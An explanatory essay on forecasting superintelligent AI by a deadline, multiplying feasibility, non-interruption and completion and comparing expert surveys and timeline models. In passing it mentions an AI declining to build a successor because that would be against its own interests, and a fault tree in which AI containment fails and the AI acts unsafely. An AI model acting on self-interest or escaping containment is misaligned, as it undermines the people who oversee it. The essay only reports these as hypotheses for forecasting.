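# Forecasting superintelligent AI by a deadline from three factors: whether it is feasible, whether work is interrupted, and whether it is finished in time

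## The three factors and the rule that joins them

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. Nobody has built it, but people have speculated about it since at least the 1960s. For most of that time they argued over whether it could exist at all, but by late 2026 much of the argument is about when it will arrive. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other views from the same weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and security are in much better shape.

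The probability of superintelligence by a deadline, T, is more useful than a yes-or-no forecast because many decisions depend on when it might arrive. A legislature that expects superintelligence around 2070 can wait for better evidence before it writes rules, and a student with the same expectation can mostly ignore the question when choosing a profession. Both would have to reconsider if the chance of superintelligence by 2030 were 30%.

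Preparing for the future seems to require some ability to predict it. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that predictability is irrelevant and that good preparation depends on learning from experience, watching the present closely and having resilient institutions. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) responds that lessons from the past are useful only to someone who predicts that they will still apply, and that the other two methods also depend on prediction. But he concedes that needing a realistic picture of the future does not mean anyone can have one.

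### Degrees of belief and the chain rule

A probability here is a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the next decade many times and count how often superintelligence arrives. A forecaster who gives it a 40% chance is about as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn with 40 red balls in 100. Two careful people can reach different probabilities from the same evidence, and one outcome will rarely show which of them was right. A long record of forecasts is a better test, because about four in ten of the events that a good forecaster puts at 40% should happen.

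Most of what follows rests on conditional probability, which is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The notation is P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B". A runner's chance of finishing a marathon in under four hours might be 30% on the morning of the race and 80% given that she passes halfway in an hour and fifty minutes. The definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

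P(A | B) is the share of cases with B in which A also happens. Multiplying this share by P(B) gives the probability that both happen, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B). Repeating the step with a third event gives a product of three terms, called the chain rule.

To use it here, the forecaster needs three events that together amount to superintelligence by the deadline. *Feasibility* is the probability that people can build superintelligence at all, physically and with technology they could develop. It has no clock in it, so a machine that would take five hundred years of work still counts as feasible. *Non-interruption* is the probability that nothing halts or derails development before it is finished; a world war could do that, and so could a treaty. *Completion* is the probability that developers finish by the deadline, given that the thing is feasible and nothing interrupts them. The chain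 rule then says:

P(superintelligence by T) = P(feasible) × P(not interrupted | feasible) × P(finished by T | feasible, not interrupted)

The multiplication rule works even when the factors affect one another, though people often object to products like this on that ground. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies the same rule to AI catastrophes, notes that it "requires no independence assumption". The rule does require the forecaster to estimate each factor under its stated condition. Suppose superintelligence is feasible and the work is visibly getting close. Governments would then have more reason to step in than if research had stalled, so P(not interrupted | feasible) may well be lower than a general guess at the chance of an undisturbed decade. Using the general guess would be a mistake in the input rather than a flaw in the rule.

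Take a toy case, with numbers chosen only for the arithmetic. A forecaster puts feasibility at 0.95, non-interruption at 0.8 and completion at 0.5:

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.38

Picturing 1,000 equally likely futures shows how the three factors combine. In 950 of them, people can build superintelligence. Something interrupts the work in a fifth of those, or 190, which leaves 760. Developers meet the deadline in half of the 760, or 380. Of the other 620 futures, superintelligence is impossible in 50, something stops the work in 190, and the work continues but misses the deadline in 380.

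Multiplying the three factors gives a reasonable first approximation, but it needs correcting once timing matters. The chance of an interruption depends on how long the work takes, since a war in 2034 can't interrupt a project that finishes in 2030. An interruption may also be temporary. A two-year halt can greatly reduce the chance of finishing by 2030 but barely change the chance of finishing by 2045. A proper calculation has to track progress and the risk of interruption together, year by year.

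### What the split is for

Multiplying three guesses shows what a forecast depends on, though it doesn't make any of the guesses better. Two forecasters might both give a 19% chance of superintelligence by some year. One multiplies 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5, because she expects governments to stop the work. The other multiplies 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.25, because he thinks the engineering will take longer. If negotiations over a treaty to halt AI development collapse, she should raise her forecast a good deal, perhaps nearly to 38%, while he has much less reason to change his.

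Separating the factors also shows which disagreements most affect the forecast. In the toy case, proof that superintelligence is possible would raise feasibility from 0.95 to 1 and the final answer from 38% to 40%. Raising completion from 0.5 to 0.7 would instead bring the answer to 53%.

A dispute from November 2026 follows this pattern. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Based on this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. A SAR is an AI good enough that a company would rely on it alone instead of its human researchers. The paper also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches top human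 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive by the end of that year. TED-AI is slightly less capable than superintelligence as defined above, but close enough that critics treat the two as one forecast.

One critic, Tadepalli (2026), had earlier written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, but argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they should not change the minds of people who doubt the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which is evidence about reaching SAR. People with longer timelines mostly doubt the next step, to TED-AI, because they think it depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in fields other than AI research. METR's report does not address that step.

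Of the three factors, this disagreement is mainly about completion. Both sides can grant that superintelligence is feasible and still disagree about how long the remaining work will take. (A doubter who believes progress will hit a permanent ceiling, and not just be slow, is disputing feasibility and needs different evidence.) A measure of how quickly AI improves in fields where experience is slow or expensive to gather would help settle the disagreement, but another month of faster AI research would not. The disagreement has little to do with non-interruption, partly because the SAR forecast is explicitly made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That is a legitimate way to forecast, but it gives no probability of a slowdown, so a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to supply one.

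### Chalmers's argument and other ancestors

The three-way split has no known original source, and the names feasibility, non-interruption and completion are only descriptive labels. The ideas behind it are older. The closest precedent is the philosopher David Chalmers's argument about the "singularity", or intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

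*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which Chalmers also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This is a much higher bar than outperforming the best experts. The paper argues that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long, AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. The qualification applies to each step.

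For AI, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so deliberate engineers ought to manage it faster. For AI+, the argument is that people will probably reach AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm that they can improve and run for longer. The last step depends on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and it could fail. If one generation gains 10%, the next 5% and the one after 2.5%, and the gains keep halving, the total improvement levels off at about 21%, far less than the difference between a mouse and a human.

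The time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers's credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", and he would have been surprised to see it within three decades of 2010. Sixteen years later, people are debating whether it could arrive by 2027.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. He sorts defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are cases where the builders could go on but do not want to, or where others stop them by legal, financial or military means. The builder could also be an AI+ that declines to create a successor because it judges that a successor would be against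 its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the more likely kind, but that it is far from obvious there will be any. He also says that considerations internal to AI cannot exclude defeaters. Forecasters therefore have to draw their evidence on non-interruption largely from politics and from the record of wars and depressions.

Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, since that would reduce the conclusion to the nearly trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. A three-factor forecast can run into the same problem. If every cause of delay counts as an interruption, completion becomes certain by definition, and all the real uncertainty moves into the estimate for non-interruption, where nobody can examine it. It can also be unclear whether an obstacle belongs under interruption or feasibility. A lack of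 resources might keep people from using a capacity they had, or it might mean they never had the capacity. Chalmers says the line is blurry and doesn't matter much for the argument. It matters more when each factor has its own probability, and the practical answer is to assign each obstacle to one factor and count it once.

Chalmers's argument contains all three factors, though he does not multiply them. The premises cover feasibility, the qualification about defeaters covers non-interruption, and "before long" covers completion. Because "before long" allows centuries, completion is easy to grant. With a deadline five years away, it may well be the hardest of the three to estimate.

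Chalmers had a similar aim, to make sceptics say exactly what they reject. The journal that published his paper ran 26 responses, and in *The Singularity: A Reply* he judged the aim partially successful. Three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with the arguments in detail, while the other four expressed doubts without really saying which premise was false.

Other writers have combined some of these factors, usually without a deadline. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom notes that this could be false if a technology is consistent with physical law but so difficult that even endless effort would never reach it. This is why feasibility, as defined here, depends on what people could develop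 as well as on physics. Sam Harris's TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* makes a popular version of the case. It assumes that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. It concludes that general machine intelligence will eventually follow, "unless we are interrupted". Harris adds that the rate of progress doesn't matter, which is correct for a claim about "eventually", but a claim about 2030 depends mostly on that rate.

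Barrett and Baum (2016) drew the same separation as a diagram in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their fault tree, a chart of the conditions that must hold together for an outcome to occur, has separate boxes for "superintelligence is possible" and "someone creates the AI that leads to it". They attached no probabilities or deadline. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (Nielsen, 2011) multiplies three conditional probabilities over a hundred years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies ten, several of them chances of avoiding "derailment", and estimates 0.4%.

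## Fixing the event, the deadline and the assumptions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AGI by 2043 a 0.4% chance, while Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI by the end of 2027 a 35–65% chance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do almost everything people can.) The two forecasts count different events and make different assumptions, so a reader has to account for these differences before judging who is right. If they were forecasts of the same event, at least one would be badly wrong, because an event cannot become less likely as its deadline gets later.

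### Choosing the milestone

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from Lifland's group, defines its milestones unusually exactly. The lowest is the Automated Coder, which can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must do that and also match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Using 1% of a present-day company's computing power, the SAR's taste must be worth as much as that of the company's human researchers if they were all as good as the best one. The Superintelligent AI Researcher is a higher milestone, with a lead over the company's top researcher twice as large as that researcher's lead over the median one.

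Those milestones concern AI research only, while the top two are general. TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States. Artificial superintelligence could do those jobs with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional. This definition quantifies "much better than the best humans", though no existing instrument could measure the gap.

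Anything that passes the superintelligence test also passes the TED-AI test, so superintelligence by a given date can't be more likely than TED-AI by that date, and it may be much less likely. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of full coding automation, and 60% within three years. Forecasters also use "superintelligence" for different milestones. Mowshowitz counts both SAR and TED-AI as forms of superintelligence, so "superintelligence in 2027" is easier to reach as defined in that essay than as defined in the AI Futures Model.

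Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which has two quite different definitions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines it as AI that can do the work of most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as achieved when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The 2016 definition requires less skill than TED-AI, since a typical worker is easier to match than a top expert. The 2024 definition is broader than TED-AI, because "every task" includes plumbing and surgery, and it also requires machines to be cheaper than workers. Specialists confuse the two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,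 2026), a review for RAND, at one point presents the 2024 survey's results with the 2016 definition.

"Transformative" milestones depend on what AI does to the economy. Sarma and colleagues trace the original definition to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The essay contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered defined it more narrowly, as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at roughly human cost or less.

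Transformative AGI and superintelligence are different thresholds, and either could be reached first. A system that outthinks every expert but costs thousands of dollars an hour and can't do physical work would be superintelligent without being transformative. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, since one of the delays they worry about is that a "superintelligent but expensive AGI" might itself advise people to slow down. Their 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 is therefore not an upper limit on the chance of superintelligence by then.

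A small change of wording can move the answer by decades. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The two sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116.

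### Built, deployed or announced

A milestone also needs a rule for when it has happened. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it measurably affects jobs, productivity or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. American manufacturing began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI may well move faster, because software spreads almost instantly (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system could help to deploy itself. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

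Deployment is the more useful date for someone planning schools or retraining schemes, and it is easier to observe. Existence matters more for safety and security, since a dangerous system can do harm before anyone sells it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose deployment at scale because they reasoned that the contest's organisers were worried about AI doing ordinary work in bulk, as a single superhuman attack would require neither low cost nor versatility. For superintelligence, existence seems the better default because the definition is about ability. Requiring deployment would make the completion factor also depend on power stations and customers' habits.

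Some forecasts use the date when a system becomes feasible, which is even earlier than the date when it first exists. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". For 39 narrower tasks in the same survey, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get the task done in under a year if it chose to, and respondents were to ignore whether it would. Such a forecast doesn't account for the possibility that people could build a system but decide not to.

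A company might also have superintelligence for months before telling anyone. The internal date is the one that matters if the company can use the system to build a successor, or if a rival can steal it. But outsiders can't easily check that date, so public forecasting questions tend to require an announcement. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses the date when a system is "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system finished in November 2030 and announced in February 2031 would meet a 2030 deadline by the internal date but miss it by the public one. A forecaster can estimate the internal date first and then add the expected delay before the announcement, which keeps a company's communications policy out of the estimate of technical progress.

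The deadline also needs a precise definition, because "by 2030" can mean the first day of the year or the last. If superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of arriving during 2030, the probabilities for those two dates differ by 20 percentage points. A year in a headline may be the single likeliest year of arrival (the mode) or the date by which the chance reaches 50% (the median), rather than a deadline. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, compared the group's old modal year with a later model's output at median settings. The mode can easily come before the median, and neither gives the probability for any other deadline.

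Forecasts even depend on whether the question starts from a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. The date with a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away for the first group and 17 for the second. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. Forecasters who want the chance by a deadline are asking the first question, which produces later dates, so they would do well to answer the second as well and check whether the answers agree.

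### How long a delay counts

The forecaster also needs a threshold for what counts as an interruption. With a deadline, a delay that pushes the work past it counts as much as a permanent halt, whereas only a permanent halt would matter if the question were whether people will ever build superintelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat derailment this way, counting a war if it pushes transformative AGI beyond 2043, even if the technology then arrives in 2044. The rule fits the question exactly but is awkward to apply, because whether a two-year war pushes the work past the deadline depends on how much time there was to spare. The forecaster therefore needs a view on when the work would otherwise finish before estimating the chance of interruption.

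The alternative is to fix the length of the delay in advance. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, reports on a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, that did this for pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier AI development. The panel gave separate probabilities for delays of at least one, six, 12 and 24 months. The probability of a fixed delay is easier to estimate and can be used for several deadlines, but forecasters must still judge whether the delay would cause a given deadline to be missed. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 companies shift computing power away from making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which could decide whether superintelligent AI arrives by the end of 2027.

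Treating every delay as permanent can produce a sizeable error. Suppose that, left undisturbed, developers have a 40% chance of finishing by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a one-year halt starting soon. With the halt, the chance of finishing by the end of 2030 drops to the undisturbed figure for a year earlier, which is 40%. So the forecast is

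0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.52

Multiplying 0.55 by 0.8 and stopping there gives 44%, as if a halted project could never finish.

### What Müller and Bostrom asked

The Müller and Bostrom survey is a good one to practise on, because its headline numbers travel without their conditions. Müller and Bostrom ran it in 2012 and 2013, though a preprint from 2025 can make it look like current opinion. They invited about 550 people in four groups, and 170 answered:

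| Group | Answered | Median year for 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
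| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All respondents | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Across all respondents, the median dates for HLMI were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Respondents were told to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2040 date is therefore a forecast for a world where no major war or collapse disrupts science. It may also exclude a treaty against AI, depending on how each respondent read "negative disruption".

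The next question dropped that assumption and made another. It asked respondents to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point. They then gave the chance that, within two years or within 30, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is the source of the 10% and 75%. Neither is a forecast of superintelligence by any calendar date. Nor is it right to add 30 years to 2040 and announce a 75% chance by 2070. If the 75% holds whenever HLMI arrives, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 contributes 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, to the chance of superintelligence by 2070. HLMI that arrives after 2040 contributes something more, but the two answers don't show how much. (Combining two medians like this is only approximate anyway, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have it for the other.)

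Another condition on the survey's results is that the averages cover only respondents who named a year. Respondents could tick "never" instead, and seven did so for the 50% mark and 28 for the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out, which excluded some of the people who doubt feasibility most. If they had counted "never" as a very late date, the medians would have stayed the same or moved later.

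The sample also skews towards early dates. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while the largest group came from AGI conferences, whose attendees might be predisposed to expect HLMI soon. The group medians support this. The AGI group's median was 2040, the same as the overall median, while those of the other three groups fell between 2048 and 2050. The most-cited authors also gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years, compared with 75% overall. Müller and Bostrom worried about the people who hadn't replied, one of whom, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 of these people to answer, but only three did, far too few to show whether non-response had skewed the results.

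A decade later, Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group a similar question. Their median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI, and 60% within 30 years. The two-year figure matches the earlier survey's, even though the later definition of HLMI was harder to meet.

### Conditional and all-things-considered forecasts

An all-things-considered forecast is meant to cover every way things could go, including interruptions. A conditional forecast holds only under a stated assumption, which may be in the question, in brackets after the number, or many pages away. Sarma and colleagues say in an introductory chapter that their analysis largely assumes current trends in investment and improvement will persist. They list things that could break those trends, including regulation and public backlash, which are interruptions, and a technical plateau,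 which belongs under feasibility or completion.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability and deadline | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI: most professions, as well as a typical human | 50% by 2040 | No major disruption of science; "never" answers left out |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption of science |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 | None stated about disruption |
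| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% by the end of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Transformative AGI, deployed at scale | 0.4% by 2043 | None; the estimate includes interruptions |

Only the HLMI question in the 2023 survey told respondents to assume away disruption, and Grace and colleagues name this as one possible reason for the 69-year gap. Other possible reasons are that respondents first had to think through specific occupations, and that some may have read "full automation" as requiring adoption. Fear of disruption could move a median by 69 years because medians are very sensitive where a forecast rises slowly. If the undisturbed chance is 50% by 2047 and rises to 65% by 2116, a 23% chance of a permanent halt would move the median from 2047 to 2116, but would lower the 2047 probability by less than 12 percentage points. This is a good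 reason to compare forecasts at one deadline instead of by their medians.

The AI Futures Project calls a forecast "all-things-considered" when it starts from a model's output and adjusts for whatever the model leaves out. Lifland and colleagues apply the term to their November 2026 forecasts, even though those forecasts are conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Someone who reads the 50% for TED-AI by the end of 2027 as an unconditional probability therefore implicitly assumes there is no chance of such a slowdown.

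The repair is to add the missing branch:

P(TED-AI by T) = P(no slowdown) × P(TED-AI by T | no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(TED-AI by T | slowdown)

Oscar did a more detailed version of this, using delays of different lengths. He added a delay drawn from the Swift Centre panel's forecast to each of the AI Futures Project's dates for TED-AI. The delays average about eight months, with a median of about four, and they make the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far off. Oscar doubts this, because governments would have more time to act if it were far off.

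A reader can also correct for interruption twice. Five of the ten factors in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are the chances of avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic and depression, and their product is about 0.38. The final estimate of 0.4% already includes these factors, so multiplying it by, say, 0.8 for the risk of war or a treaty counts the same risks again. To use a different estimate of those risks, a reader would first divide the 0.4% by 0.38, which gives about 1.1%, and then multiply by their own probability of avoiding derailment.

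It is harder to tell whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts account for war. The clause about slowdowns doesn't exclude a war that cuts off the supply of chips, so on a literal reading the forecast already allows for one. But in December 2025 Lifland explained that the final forecast was later than the model's output mainly because of unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data. Adding a separate factor for war would fill a gap if the forecast gave war little weight, but would double-count the risk if war already had full weight.

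## Estimating whether superintelligence can be built

"Feasible" can mean that physics allows superintelligence, that people could eventually develop the technology, or that someone could afford to build it. Something can be feasible in one sense but not another. For example, a spacecraft that travels at a tenth of the speed of light breaks no physical law, but people may never work out how to build one, and a working design might still cost more than any country could pay.

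Feasibility covers physics and technology, while cost mostly belongs under completion because prices change. If the first superintelligent machine would cost ten times the world's annual output today, the forecaster needs to estimate when the price will fall far enough. Cost counts against feasibility only if it could never fall far enough, for example because the machine would need more energy than people could ever collect. The cost of running the machine afterwards matters for forecasts of cheap, widely used AI, but not for a forecast that superintelligence will exist.

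### Possibility in a fault tree

At the top of Barrett and Baum's fault tree is a global catastrophe caused by superintelligence. It requires six conditions, each with its own box:

- Superintelligence from an AI "takeoff", in which AIs build ever more intelligent AIs, is possible.
- People create a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
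- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Because all six conditions must hold, the catastrophe can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence is possible can't give the catastrophe more than 30%, however pessimistic they are about the other conditions. The last three conditions don't affect whether superintelligence arrives. Containment can affect it, because Barrett and Baum include measures that stop a seed AI from improving itself. In a three-factor forecast, those measures would count as an interruption.

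The possibility box is also narrower than feasibility. If people could build superintelligence only through ordinary engineering, without self-improving AI, the claim in the box would be false but superintelligence would still be feasible.

Lower in the tree, Barrett and Baum list several routes to a seed AI, any one of which is enough. People might design a general AI from scratch, build an AI that is good at AI research but poor at most other things, borrow part of the brain's design, or emulate a whole brain. Having several routes raises the odds that at least one is workable. If three routes had independent chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of being workable, the probability that at least one would work is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.88. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, since one unknown fact about intelligence could block all three routes. If the second and third routes could work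 only when the first did, the probability would be just 0.6.

### The case for a high number

Brains are physical systems that produce general intelligence, so Chalmers thinks people could build AI by emulating a brain. This would require scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model. All three steps are very hard, but none requires a theory of how intelligence works.

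The evolution of human intelligence is about as strong as evidence could be that physics allows intelligence, at least at the human level. It is weaker evidence that people could develop the technology, because evolution had an enormous amount of time and may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Its success on Earth doesn't show that the odds were good, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it succeeded.

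The brain argument also stops at the human level, because emulating a person more faithfully does not make the emulation more intelligent. To forecast superintelligence, the forecaster also needs some reason to think that humans are not at or near a ceiling. Chalmers considers three ways they might be. People could be as intelligent as any system can be, they could be at a local peak with no easy path upwards, or they could be able to create systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. He finds none of these very plausible, and it would be an odd coincidence if any were true. Evolution does not select for intelligence regardless of other needs. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would tend to stop enlarging them once the benefit of extra thinking no longer outweighed the need for extra food, which could happen well short of any physical limit. *On Formally Undecidable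 Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) concludes that if general AI is possible, superintelligence is "almost surely" possible too. That seems right as a claim about physics, but it is more of a guess about what people could develop.

Machines also have advantages that don't depend on better designs. Developers can copy a program in minutes, whereas training a surgeon takes more than a decade. They can run software faster on better chips and make it bigger. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Together, these trends are equivalent to computation growing roughly 13-fold a year, far faster than anyone could enlarge a brain.

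How much a machine gains from being copied and sped up depends on its starting ability. An average mathematician running a hundred times faster would do a century of average mathematics every year, but might never prove a great theorem. A machine that started at the level of a top expert would, once copied and sped up, be well ahead of any single human on work that has a deadline or can be divided into parts. Copying and speed therefore do more to turn expert-level AI into superintelligence than to produce expert-level AI.

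### Objections from logic and philosophy

One famous objection starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could follow, cannot prove some true sentence. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human can see that the sentence is true, so no machine can equal a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The usual reply is that a human knows the sentence is true only if she knows the system is consistent, and nobody could know that about a system as complicated as a brain.

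Chalmers also replies that even if Penrose's physics is correct, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes, because Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system. If Penrose is right, today's computers are the wrong kind of machine, and the right kind may be a very long way off. That would lower completion a great deal but feasibility only a little. Hubert Dreyfus's objection that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules has even less force now, because the neural networks behind current AI don't work that way either.

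John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack understanding, or a mind. Forecasters can set this aside because superintelligence is defined by how well a system performs tasks. A more serious objection is that something non-physical might affect what brains do, and that no machine could imitate it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter closed. The objection might justify a percentage point or so of doubt that superintelligence can be built.

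### Whether people are clever enough

Barrett and Baum cite Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that it is far from certain that humans could ever create human-level AI, or that such an AI could create more intelligent successors. This argument is harder to dismiss than Penrose's, because the existence of brains proves that intelligence is possible but doesn't prove that brains are able to design it. By 2010, when Chalmers was writing, every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and he thought this should change people's minds to some extent.

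Builders don't need to understand what they build. Evolution produced human intelligence with no understanding at all. In machine learning, engineers write a procedure for learning from data, and the procedure produces abilities that nobody knows how to write down. People only need to be clever enough to design the procedure, which is a much lower requirement. Even so, a learning procedure might need more data or computation than people could ever supply, and most of the remaining doubt about feasibility probably comes from this possibility. Calling feasibility "far from certain" is still compatible with giving it a probability of 0.9.

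### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A commenter on *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* compared the essay's probabilities to counting angels on the head of a pin. The commenter argued that nobody has a measure of intelligence that is valid beyond the human range, and that even the measures used within that range are disputed.

The objection is fair when someone talks of a machine with an IQ of 1,000. It is weaker against a definition based on tasks, because people can compare two systems at proving theorems or diagnosing illnesses without deciding what intelligence is. Chalmers similarly restates the intelligence explosion in terms of two abilities. One, G, grows in proportion when a system uses it to build a successor. The other, H, is an ability people care about that rises along with G. Programming might serve as G and some kind of reasoning as H. If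 people can build a machine that is better than they are at G, there will be an explosion in G unless something prevents it, and H will rise too.

The restated argument still depends on abilities rising together. They tend to do so in humans but may not in machines, so a machine could become far better than people at programming and stay mediocre at much else. Chalmers suspects that scientific ability is more likely than happiness to rise along with other abilities. Such uneven progress would be a problem for a forecast of rapid arrival, but less of one for feasibility, since people could build separate systems for the neglected tasks and join them together, however long it took.

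### Sceptics' numbers

*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) assumes that a person should expect to be a fairly typical conscious mind, with more weight on bigger minds. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own existence as an observer, not to the company.) If conscious superintelligent machines will one day exist in large numbers, a human is extremely atypical, so finding oneself human is evidence that those machines will never exist.

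Many people would reject the assumption about typicality, and the machines might not be conscious. Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish why superintelligence never arrives, because a permanent ban or human extinction would explain the evidence as well as impossibility would. A forecaster who accepts the argument therefore can't apply its full effect to the feasibility estimate.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) notes that most people who call superintelligence impossible still give it a very small probability, usually above zero. It is more useful to ask these sceptics which obstacle they have in mind, and how sure they are of it, than to ask them to prove that superintelligence could never arise. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) suggests asking for such a proof, but that is too much to ask, because a sceptic without one might still be right to put the probability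 at 50%.

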